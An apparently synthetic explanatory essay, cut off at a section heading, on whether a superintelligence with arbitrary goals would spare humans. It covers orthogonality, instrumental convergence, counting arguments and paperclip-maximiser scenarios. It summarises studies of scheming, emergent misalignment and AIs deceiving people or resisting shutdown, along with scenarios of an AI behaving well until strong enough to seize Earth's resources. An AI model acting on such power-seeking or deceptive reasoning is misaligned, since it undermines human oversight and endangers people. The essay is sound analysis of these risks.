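# Whether a superintelligence with arbitrary goals would preserve humans and human-made goods

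## The question and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is an artificial system far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task, including planning and engineering. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for more than twenty years about what one would do if its goals were not the ones its makers intended. According to a well-known argument, it would use up or displace humans and the things they make, even without hostility, because their matter and energy would serve its goals better in some other form. The question here is what follows if alignment, the effort to give a superintelligence suitable goals, fails. How likely it is to fail is a separate question.

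### Superintelligence, standard humans and human-made goods

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect far superior to even the most gifted people in almost all areas, among them original scientific work, sound judgement and dealing with others. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it could do only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community achieve what no individual can, but they do not qualify either, because they are too loosely joined to count as intellects and do worse than one person at some tasks, such as holding a conversation. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, requires a system to perform either far better than every human or as well as possible in every cognitive domain. The second option covers games like noughts and crosses, in which no machine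 can beat a careful human. Both definitions concern only ability, while most of the dispute is about the system's goals.

A standard human is a biological human who has not been uploaded or radically altered. To upload someone is to scan their brain in fine detail and run the same structures as software, with memory and personality intact. People have long disagreed about whether the resulting program would still be that person, and this report does not need to settle the question. An upload needs no air, food or planet, so a superintelligence could preserve uploads without preserving standard humans.

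A human-made good is an object, artwork or service that a human produces. The definition depends on origin rather than quality, since a superintelligence could presumably make a better chair than any carpenter. If it still wanted the carpenter's chair because of who made it or how, it would have a preference for origin. Such a preference is easy to confuse with a stake in the maker's trade. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, remarks that the Luddite handloom weavers may have had good reasons to oppose mechanised looms, which made cloth more efficiently and made their skills obsolete. The weavers stood to lose their livelihood, whereas a customer who pays extra for handwoven cloth that nobody can tell from machine-made cloth has a preference for origin.

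### The Jupiter brain

A superintelligence could want a whole planet as material for a computer. The stock example is the Jupiter brain, a hypothetical computer with roughly the mass of a giant planet. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, worked out the physical limits on such a machine and tentatively credited the term to Perry Metzger. The idea is probably older. In *Meme trace*, a mailing-list post, Sandberg (1999) traces it to Keith Henson, who had proposed converting Jupiter into hardware to run copies of himself.

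Sandberg starts from scarcity to explain why anyone would build one. A growing civilisation needs more information processing. When its parts compete for a scarce resource, each has a motive to increase the supply. The larger supply allows more growth, which creates new scarcity. He expects this loop to continue until it reaches the limits of technology or physics. He also thinks minds would benefit from living as software, which takes fewer resources to sustain than a body and is easier to redesign.

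Four physical limits then shape the machine. The first is density, because every memory element takes up space. Sandberg uses the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler's estimate of about ten atoms per bit, or some 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. The second is speed, because a molecular component that switches more than about 10¹⁵ times a second needs energies that break its own chemical bonds. Since single processors therefore stop improving at some point, a more powerful computer must have more of them, which makes it larger.

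Signals take longer to cross a larger mind. Light needs 0.03 seconds to cover 9,000 kilometres, and in that time a component that switches every trillionth of a second goes through tens of billions of cycles. A planet-sized mind would therefore have to be a hierarchy, with fast small parts under slow large ones. The last limit is heat. Erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 joules of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. That is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and a hundredth of that at 3 kelvin. Heat arises throughout the volume but leaves through the surface, and volume grows faster than surface. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg calculates that a sphere with the power density of a human brain, cooled only by its own thermal radiation, could have a radius of about two kilometres before it melted.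 Larger machines must run cold and slow, pump their heat out to radiators, or use reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits.

Sandberg's worked example, Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like carbon with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, close to the size at which gravity would crush the bonds in its interior. It runs at 4 kelvin and could store up to 10⁴⁷ bits. Its mass is about 10²⁵ kilograms, or 1.8 Earths. Jupiter's mass is 318 Earths, according to the European Space Agency's *Facts about Jupiter*, so the best-known design for a Jupiter brain has less than one per cent of Jupiter's mass. Sandberg concedes in a comment under the blog post that the name is a bit misleading, and the post concludes that asteroid-sized computers would be far easier to build.

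None of this limits how much matter a builder could use in total, since an agent that cannot build one enormous computer can build many smaller ones. Robert Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, dismissed the solid planet-sized machine as obsolete for such reasons: it would waste most of its energy pumping coolant, and it could not use a star's full output without melting. He preferred the Matrioshka brain, which he says would use more resources, taking the whole power output of a star and all the useful construction material of a solar system.

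Earth's share of the useful matter in the solar system depends on what counts as useful. Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and helium, while Zeus is made of carbon. Sandberg estimates that, excluding the Sun and those two gases, the solar system contains about 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms of matter, which is less than thirty times Earth's mass. Earth is tiny compared with Jupiter, but it makes up three or four per cent of the material that a builder of solid machines would want.

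### Five outcomes

Suppose that a superintelligence starts to build on this scale. Writers who ask whether it would "preserve" humanity often run together outcomes that have little in common:

1. Humans live on a living Earth, with its oceans, forests and sunlight.
2. The biosphere is gone, and humans live in an artificial habitat.
3. Humans exist only as uploads, or as records from which something could reconstruct them.
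4. Human artefacts remain, and there are no humans in any form.
5. Nothing remains.

Standard humans are alive only on the living Earth and in the habitat, and the price of keeping them differs enormously between the two. A living Earth ties up a planet and its share of sunlight. A habitat needs a sealed structure and a power supply. Records need almost nothing. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), estimated that a human brain would fit into fewer than 10¹⁵ bits, and a human with body and immediate surroundings into perhaps 10¹⁸. At Drexler's density, everyone now alive would fit, surroundings and all, into less than two cubic metres. (That is storage. Running eight billion minds would take a good deal more.)

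An argument that establishes one of these outcomes may not support the others. For example, a superintelligence that is curious about humans has a reason to keep good records of them, but those records may be enough to satisfy its curiosity. Paintings can be preserved in a museum after there are no painters left, while services such as haircuts and live concerts cannot be stored. A superintelligence that values cathedrals has a reason to preserve existing ones, but it has a reason to keep masons only if it also wants humans to build new ones.

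### The orthodox argument

The argument that humans would not be spared relies on a distinction between two sorts of goal. A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is what it wants because it helps to achieve something else, as a music lover might want money to buy a piano. With that in hand, the argument takes five steps:

1. The final goals of a superintelligence can be more or less arbitrary.
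2. Most possible final goals do not mention humans.
3. More resources (matter, energy, computing power) serve most final goals.
4. Humans and Earth consist of such resources, or use them.
5. So a superintelligence will spare humans only if it has some special reason to do so.

Readers usually associate this view with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bostrom named the main premises. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. He makes the fourth step in a footnote, where he writes that humans might be threats and that "they certainly constitute physical resources". The argument's best-known example, a paperclip maximiser whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips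 as possible, appears in his 2003 paper.

Bostrom's own statements are more careful than the five-step version. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and he notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Judging which of these minds are likely requires knowing how real systems acquire their goals. The word "most" in the second and third steps raises a similar problem, because there is no agreed way to count goals and engineers do not choose them at random.

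The conclusion is also weaker than a prediction of extinction, because it allows that the system might have a special reason to preserve humans or human-made goods. Its goals might include a slight concern for humans, meaning a preference just strong enough to spend a tiny share of all resources on them, or a preference for things with a particular origin. The reason could also lie outside its goals, since a system that cared nothing for humans might still find them useful or think it prudent to leave them alone.

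### Expected utility, linear utility and diminishing returns

Whether a slight concern is enough depends on how the rest of the goal values resources. In the standard model, a consistent agent maximises expected utility. It assigns each outcome a number, called utility, for how well that outcome satisfies the agent's goals. For each action, it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the products. Then it takes the action with the highest total.

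Suppose two such agents, A and B, are in a world with 100 units of resources, one of which is Earth. A has linear utility, so every unit is worth the same, here one point, and all 100 are worth 100 points. B has diminishing returns, which means that additional resources are worth less the more it already has. Its first ten units are worth 50 points, the next ten 25, the next ten 12.5, and so on, halving each time, for a total of about 99.9. The last ten units are worth only about 0.1 points together, or about 0.01 each.

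Suppose both agents also care slightly about humans, and each gains 0.1 points if it leaves Earth alone. A still takes Earth, because taking it scores 100 points and leaving it scores 99.1. B leaves Earth alone, because doing so gains 0.1 points and loses only 0.01.

Using the same numbers, suppose each agent can choose between 50 units for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of all 100 units and a 40 per cent chance of none. A gambles, because the gamble has an expected utility of 60 and the certain 50 units have a utility of 50. B takes the certain 50 units, because they are worth 96.9 points to it and the gamble is worth only 59.9. An agent like B therefore has much less to gain than one like A from a fight it might lose.

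Diminishing returns alone do not protect anyone, though. Without the slight concern, B also takes Earth, because 0.01 points is more than nothing. Bostrom gives the extreme example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop as long as checking doesn't require giving up anything it values and no other action has a higher expected value.

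### One superintelligence or many

The agent discussed so far has no rivals. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its territory. A superintelligence without rivals would be a singleton, as would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic if no independent space colony lay within reach. A singleton may contain many agents with different aims, as a liberal state does, and it could even arise without a ruler, from a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself. Any number of AIs would therefore form a singleton if one agreement bound them all, but not if they could not bind one another.

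The distinction matters because a singleton with a slight concern for humans could act on it without losing ground to rivals. In a world of many competing AIs, selection may favor agents that grow or copy themselves faster, and one that sets a planet aside for humans may fall behind. This leads to the objection that competition would eliminate any preference for humans or human-made goods that puts an AI at a disadvantage. Bostrom points out that a singleton could hold such pressure in check by deliberately changing which traits lead to success.

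Rivalry can also weaken the orthodox argument. Bostrom's case for unlimited resource acquisition mainly concerns a singleton, and he allows that a latecomer might find all accessible resources already taken. He adds that an agent unsure whether it has powerful rivals faces strategic considerations that nobody yet fully understands. In 2005 he thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, but he called the question open.

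## Whether the goals of a superintelligence could be arbitrary

The orthodox argument begins with the claim that a superintelligence could have almost any final goal. If great intelligence instead led to certain goals, and those goals included preserving humans, then humans might be safe even if every attempt at alignment failed.

### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 Bostrom described intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent. The axes are orthogonal, meaning that an agent's intelligence does not determine its final goals, or the reverse. He defines intelligence narrowly, as roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. A very intelligent agent in this sense could use all of its skill to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

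Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal must also connect with the way the agent makes decisions, which takes some processing power. An intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. None of these exceptions rules out a goal for omitting humans.

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes there is water in the next room will fetch it only if she wants water. If Hume was right, an AI could have every true belief about ethics and no desire to act on any of them. This is Bostrom's first answer to the natural objection that a very intelligent agent would learn what is good and then want to do it.

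Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom adds three arguments that don't depend on it. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. An agent might also be highly intelligent without having those beliefs. Or someone might build a system that had nothing like human beliefs and desires but still searched effectively for ways to reach whatever goal it had.

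A philosophy blog post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), finds all three unconvincing. It argues that skill at planning includes forming accurate beliefs, so an agent that misses the moral facts (if there are any) seems less intelligent. The appeal to an alien system assumes what it is supposed to prove, that such a system could pursue any given goal. The post also doubts that other desires could always override moral beliefs, because believing that something is wrong would presumably give an agent a decisive reason not to do it. Bostrom has the better case on this last point, because people often do what they sincerely believe to be wrong, and he only needs an agent like that to be possible.

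The two also disagree about a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain as most people do, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man might still be an excellent planner, and so intelligent in the sense the thesis requires. The blog post calls this "a dubious definitional game". But the definition suits the question of what a system would do, because an agent that is very good at getting what it wants has a large effect on the world whether or not philosophers would call it rational.

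### Armstrong's three stages

Bostrom mostly defends the thesis against objections. His Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong argues for it more directly in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, so he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He then argues in three stages that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any of the remaining goals.

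Armstrong starts with agents that exist only in theory. One is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. No computer could run it, but the model works equally well for any reward. Armstrong imagines asking an agent of this kind to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue some goal, G. If the design succeeds, a machine with goal G is physically possible. Anyone who denies that every goal is possible for such a machine has to say that for some G the design must fail, and that a human society with huge resources and a million years to work on it would fail too, as would every possible course of evolution.

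If people can build AIs of human ability, Armstrong thinks they can probably give them any goal that some human has had. Those goals range from a saint's to a serial killer's. People will pursue an even wider range of goals as a means to something else. A man with a gun to his head will work hard at almost any task, and the gun makes him no less intelligent. A programmer could build a similar threat into an AI, with a simple routine that measures progress towards a goal G and punishes the rest of the program when progress stops.

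Armstrong considers the thesis most vulnerable at the third stage, where the AI is superhuman, because the process that produces a superintelligence might not be able to reach every goal. He distinguishes *incompleteness*, where no superintelligence designed by humans could have certain large categories of goals, from *convergence*, where all of them would end up with one of a small set of goals. He finds convergence very unlikely because designers who wanted a different goal would have to fail every time, even if they foresaw the problem and tried to prevent it. He admits that this argument is weaker against incompleteness.

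He also describes a way to build such an agent. Someone with an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world, could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI would ask the oracle what would happen after each available action, then choose the action that best serves G. Together they would be a superintelligence with goal G, so anyone who rejects the thesis must also hold that oracles are impossible.

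In another of Armstrong's designs, a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligence and keeps it working towards G. Armstrong says this design fails if the superintelligence can trick any committee, and one that can take planets apart might well be able to. He does not claim to have proved the thesis for machines that people could actually build. He concludes that high intelligence puts very little constraint on an agent's goals.

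### From possible goals to likely ones

An agent can be possible but very unlikely. Armstrong points out that a particular team will build the first AIs with particular methods, probably aiming at a narrow range of goals. For such a team, he writes, the orthogonality thesis is "mainly limited to a warning".

Those who expect a superintelligence to be indifferent to humans therefore need another premise, and many of them use a counting argument. The essay *counting arguments in ai safety*, which criticises this practice, gives a plain version of the argument. Of the vast number of goals a superintelligence could have, only a tiny fraction are compatible with human survival. Unless there is good reason to think that training favours those goals, the superintelligence will probably have others.

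The essay replies with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The puzzle is how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle. Picking the two endpoints at random gives a probability of one in three. Picking a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at a right angle gives one in two. Picking the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives one in four. All three methods seem fair, so the question has no answer until someone says how the chord is chosen. A "random" goal is ambiguous in the same way, because there are many ways to list the possible goals and each gives human-friendly ones a different share.

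A more specific dispute concerns how neural networks learn. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) asks whether AIs would fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. His case depends largely on the idea that many different goals would give a system reason to do this, while an honest system needs fairly specific ones. He calls his version of the argument "hazy" because he does not set probabilities by counting goals.

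Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn to add. They give the example of a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 sample problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 samples right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions are useless on new problems, because one picked at random has one chance in 19,999 of getting each new problem right. By that reasoning, the network should memorise the samples and fail at everything else, but such networks do learn to solve new problems.

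Networks can fit their training examples and still fail on new ones. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do almost perfectly on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but arrived at one that got 98.5 per cent of the new examples right.

These results show that training does not choose solutions at random, but not which goals it favours. The trainers could check every sum, but nobody can check in advance how a system will behave once it has powers it never had in training. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that the tendency towards simple solutions can even work against alignment. A rule of thumb that satisfies the trainers in most cases may be simpler to learn than the objective they intended, so a model may settle on it even if only the intended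 objective fits all the training data.

In the comments under *counting arguments in ai safety*, one reader defends counting, but only as a way to set the starting odds. By his figures, which he admits are invented, a random superintelligent network has an almost unimaginably small chance of being friendly. Training on human text raises that chance to about 20 per cent, and further training to perhaps 50, so even on this view the outcome depends almost entirely on training. The essay's author replies with an analogy from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishing fraction would give it legs, yet evolution still produces legs. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to find a training process that produces a superintelligence that spares humans.

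Belrose and Pope also deny that a trained network has a "goal slot", a separate part that holds its goal and could hold any other. Training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts, so they expect a collection of habits triggered by different situations. Some evidence from language models fits this. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the models it tested from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI did not fully use their abilities to pursue a given goal. This is a reason not to assume those models have a single final goal, although later and more capable systems may differ.

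### What training has produced so far

Bostrom remarked in 2012 that an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, would be not just possible but easier to create than one with human-like values. Language models complicate this claim, because they already have concepts such as honesty and harm before their developers train them to behave in particular ways. They get these concepts from earlier training on an enormous amount of human writing.

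In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. He also thinks they have no drive to survive or compete, because they get their goals from users' prompts and, unlike organisms, don't have to keep themselves alive. He adds that any intelligence without values would face the frame problem, with too many possibilities to consider and no way to tell which mattered.

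This argument has gaps. A con artist has to understand honesty very well, but that doesn't make him honest. The frame problem shows that an intelligent agent needs some way to tell what is relevant, but it might judge relevance by what matters for paperclips. And if a model's goals come from prompts, a user can give it a strange goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take nearly the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect current training methods to produce alien minds with preferences very different from ours. One reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objects that they rely on an analogy with evolution and offer no theory that data could refute.

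In an essay about the book, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith takes a middle position. He thinks that learning human concepts early makes human-like motives more likely. In tests, AIs have deceived people and resisted being shut down, but mostly for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task. He had not yet seen a worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal. He still finds it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look alien if anyone really understood them.

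*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, reports an experiment on how training shapes values. The team further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and an assistant provides code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions the team had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including some that said AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect did not appear when the examples contained the same flawed code but the user had requested it for a computer security class. It therefore seems to depend more on the assistant's apparent intention than on the code itself.

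On a broader set of questions that the team had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. The effect varied greatly between models, and the team could not explain why. In the version that *Nature* published in 2026, it reached about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1, a more capable model. A chatbot's answer to a question about ruling the world is also weak evidence of what it would do if it had that power.

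Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later looked inside models that had gone wrong in this way. Their paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reported patterns of activity that correspond to a toxic character, and found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. The change in the models was apparently far from random, because the flawed code had brought out a villainous character they knew from human writing. The results also show that a narrow change in the training data can greatly shift a model's behaviour, for better or worse.

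*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more reassuring about how training goes wrong. A simple agent trained on a game with keys and chests may learn to collect keys for their own sake and ignore the chests. The paper argues that any current language model could explain why that is a mistake, and that no known case like this comes close to the failure that predictions of catastrophe require. That is a fair description of the cases so far, but a system could know why something is a mistake and still have the goal that leads to it.

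All this evidence comes from systems well short of superintelligence. It also mostly describes what training usually does, while the question here is what follows if training fails. Still, it suggests what kind of failure to expect. If a superintelligence grew out of a model trained on human writing, its goals might well be a distorted version of human ones. Such goals are more likely than random ones to involve humans in some way, though the villain in Betley's experiment shows that an AI can take an interest in humans without wishing them well.

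### Moral truth

The oldest hope is that a superintelligence would work out what is right and do it, whatever goal it started with. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) writes that this would require that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and that any such agent that has learned it is compelled to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but he doesn't rule it out.

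He also explains why an agent might never change its goal on its own. If a paperclip maximiser considered preserving ecosystems instead, it would compare the two goals by its only standard, the number of paperclips. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. It might still switch under threat. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser accepts because this results in more paperclips.

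Häggström admits that this reasoning is slightly circular. It assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal like maximising paperclips, which would be false if morality compels every sufficiently intelligent agent. The argument shows how an agent with a fixed goal would behave, but not that such an agent is possible.

A superintelligence that acted on the true morality might still not preserve humans. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which says the best outcome is the one with the most pleasure and the least suffering. The superintelligence would then turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are surely not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so it would use them as material. Bostrom discusses this case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and suggests a compromise in which humans keep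 the Milky Way and the superintelligence uses the other galaxies to produce pleasure.

Convergence on morality would therefore protect standard humans only if, under the true morality, keeping existing people matters more than anything that could be made from their atoms. Human-made goods are even less secure. If human welfare matters morally, a superintelligence might have reason to ensure that everyone has a comfortable chair without having any reason to care whether a human made it.

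### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis, at least for one kind of intelligence. They object that the argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. A superintelligence that escapes human control needs *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If each premise is true only in a different sense of "intelligence", the conclusion doesn't follow.

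Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary superintelligence whose goal is to win at the board game Go. Writers who expect a catastrophe suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that killing all humans would improve its chances. They never seem to suppose that it might also think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why an agent that can look beyond the game for threats and resources could not also question the goal of winning.

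Häggström answers by distinguishing between considering a thought and accepting it. A superintelligence could consider whether some things matter more than Go. If "matter" means "lead to more wins", the answer is no, and a highly intelligent agent would be very unlikely to get it wrong. If it means something objective, the agent's goals would change only if the Moral Realism Tall Order were true. The charge of ambiguity therefore doesn't add a separate problem for the orthodox argument, which depends here on how the dispute about moral truth is resolved.

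The one solid fact supporting Müller and Cannon is that humans reflect on their goals and revise them. Häggström attributes this to people's confusion about their final goals. Another explanation is that people have many goals and use some of them to criticise others. If training produces a collection of competing motives, as Belrose and Pope's account suggests, then a trained superintelligence might revise its goals as people do, and it could end up caring more or less about humans than it did at the start. The paperclip maximiser cannot settle whether this would happen, because it has only one goal by definition.

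### Land's objection

The English philosopher Nick Land made a different argument against the orthogonality thesis in a blog post, *Against Orthogonality* (2013). Even the thesis's defenders agree that nearly all advanced agents would share certain drives, such as the drive to improve themselves. Land thinks only these drives can last. He argues that final goals in nature have only ever developed from instrumental ones, and that a mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete one that uses it for anything else, such as making paperclips.

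The usual reply is that an agent can want more intelligence without giving up paperclips. A paperclip maximiser has good reason to make itself smarter, because a smarter agent makes more paperclips, and to protect its goal while it does so. Land's point about nature is about how evolution made minds, and engineers might make them differently. His claim about competition could be true in a world of many rivals, but a singleton would have no rivals to outcompete it. Even in a world of many rivals, the claim is about which agents would win and does not show that the others are impossible.

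Even if Land were right, humans would be no safer. An agent that wanted only to become more intelligent would want computers, and could use the planet's material to build them.

These objections do not refute the thesis as a claim about what is possible, unless the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. Humans therefore cannot count on intelligence alone to make a superintelligence care about them. But the thesis does not establish how likely it is that such care would be missing. Someone could accept every step of Armstrong's argument and still expect a superintelligence trained on human writing to care about people, at least a little.

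## Why very different goals lead to the same demand for resources

A strange goal is harmless if the agent pursues it on a small scale. A man who collects beer mats threatens nobody, however much he cares about them. The orthodox argument's conclusion that humans would lose their planet therefore depends on its third step, the claim that more matter, energy and computing power would serve almost any goal.

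### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom uses the paperclip maximiser twice in his 2003 paper. The first time, it is an example of a mind without human motives, which would resist any attempt to change its goal. Later he describes how a well-meaning team might build one by accident, by making a big mistake in designing its goal system. The resulting superintelligence turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. He didn't explain why a goal about paperclips would lead to this until nine years later.

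Yudkowsky describes a similar disaster in *Creating Friendly AI*, which Bostrom's paper cites. In what he calls the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, someone asks an AI to solve a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. Yudkowsky thought this would be easy to avoid if the AI was working on the problem because people had asked it to. An AI intelligent enough to take the solar system apart would notice that those people would rather live. He saw a serious danger in making the solution a final goal, because the AI would then lose the context of the request, including the fact that nobody wanted the answer badly enough to kill six billion people for it. He thought that only "sheer gibbering stupidity" would lead programmers to do this.

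It is not entirely clear who first thought of the paperclip example. LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk, has a wiki entry on it. The older version, *Paperclip maximizer*, credits Bostrom, while the later version, *Squiggle maximizer (formerly paperclip maximizer)*, credits a mailing-list post by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky did mention an intelligence devoted to paperclips in a March 2003 post, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference, but Bostrom may well have already written the paper by then.

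Bostrom and Yudkowsky also had different mistakes in mind. In Bostrom's story, the designers choose the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a case in which they try to give the AI some other goal, but its internal workings settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to humans. The "paperclips" would be tiny molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips, which is why the wiki renamed the entry. Given what the previous section said about training, Yudkowsky's version is more relevant today, because it doesn't require anyone to ask for paperclips. The AI's demand for resources would be the same in both cases.

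### From one factory to a planet

In the older LessWrong entry, a paperclip maximiser of roughly human ability might start by collecting paperclips, earning money to buy them, or manufacturing them. At this stage it would resemble a business with an unusual goal, and its suppliers would benefit from the trade.

Suppose an AI has forty years to make paperclips, and each year its first factory can either make a million paperclips or build another factory like itself. If the AI makes paperclips from the start, it ends up with 40 million. If it spends the first 38 years only building factories, their number doubles every year and reaches about 275 billion. Two years of production then yield about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ paperclips, more than ten billion times as many.

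These figures are invented, and a real AI would run out of metal long before the end. But they show why a goal about paperclips can lead to behaviour that has very little to do with paperclips. For 38 years the maximiser makes no paperclips and instead builds mines, power stations and robots. An AI whose goal was to make drawing pins would do much the same, so someone watching could not easily tell the two apart.

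When metal or power runs short, the AI has a reason to look for better technology and to make itself more intelligent, because both let it make more paperclips from what it has. LessWrong describes this as an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement helps with the next until the AI is far above human level. The entry adds that the scenario does not require an intelligence explosion, because if AIs already ran most of the economy, an AI of fairly ordinary intelligence might take over the rest with a single clever trick.

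An AI whose goal is to make paperclips comes into conflict with humans long before anyone dies, because steel that goes into its factories can't go into bridges. As long as the AI depends on human miners and engineers, it has a reason to pay them and keep them alive. It loses that reason once its own machines can do the work for less. From then on, the AI could make more paperclips with any resource humans still use, such as a wheat field that could hold solar panels.

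Bostrom makes the same point about an AI that wants to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible. It might cooperate with humans for years because cooperation gets it more decimals. If it later expected to get more by destroying humans, its behaviour would change at once, although its goal had stayed the same. So years of good behaviour from such an AI would prove little about what it would do in a stronger position.

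### Goals with limits

It is hardly surprising that a paperclip maximiser never has enough. A natural suggestion is to give the AI a goal with a limit.

One example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and keeps checking that it has them. Suppose it starts with a one per cent chance of having made a mistake, and each test cuts that chance by 90 per cent. The first test raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009, and the gains never reach zero.

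Even a very small downside to each test is enough to stop the agent. Suppose it also wants to save effort, and it counts the effort of each test as a loss of one millionth of the value of success. It runs four tests and stops, because a fifth would gain only nine tenths of a millionth of that value. But the downside has to matter to the agent itself, so people's need for electricity does not restrain an AI that doesn't care about people.

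A superintelligence whose goal concerns only one region of space can still have reason to gather resources from outside it. Bostrom considers one that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could use resources from the rest of the universe to build computers that work out the best arrangement of the planet, and defences to protect it. He expects gathering them to take little effort with advanced technology, because a spacecraft that can copy itself needs only one successful launch. The benefit of each new layer of defence might shrink rapidly, but so would the effort of adding it.

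A time limit on an AI's goal does more to reduce its demand for resources. An AI that cares only about paperclips made before midnight has no use for a factory that takes a year to build. It might still seize everything it could reach that day, but that would be far less than a planet. Merely caring less about the future is not enough. Suppose an agent values each year's resources five per cent less than the previous year's. Resources in the distant future are then worth almost nothing to it now, and its territory can't grow fast enough to make up for this because nothing travels faster than light. Bostrom argues that the agent would still keep expanding, because it discounts the resources needed for a future spacecraft launch by the same factor as the resources the launch would gain. A launch that would be worthwhile today would therefore still be worthwhile in the distant future.

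An AI could instead accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of producing 32 paperclips, with no preference for a higher chance. Buying a box of paperclips would qualify, but so would conquering the Earth and building a very secure paperclip factory. The goal favours neither plan, so the result depends on how the AI searches. If it considers ordinary plans first and takes the first that qualifies, it buys the box and stops.

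This variant is the most reassuring of those considered here because expansion no longer follows from the goal, but it doesn't rule expansion out. One plan that passes is to build a second AI that maximises paperclips, and an AI with no preference among the plans that pass might choose it. If the threshold is very high, such as a 99.999 per cent chance of eliminating every cancer, there may also be no modest plan that passes.

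The claim that more resources serve most goals is therefore true under three conditions: the agent compares all its options and takes the best, its goal reaches far enough into the future, and acquiring more resources means giving up little that it cares about. Many goals that sound modest meet all three conditions.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

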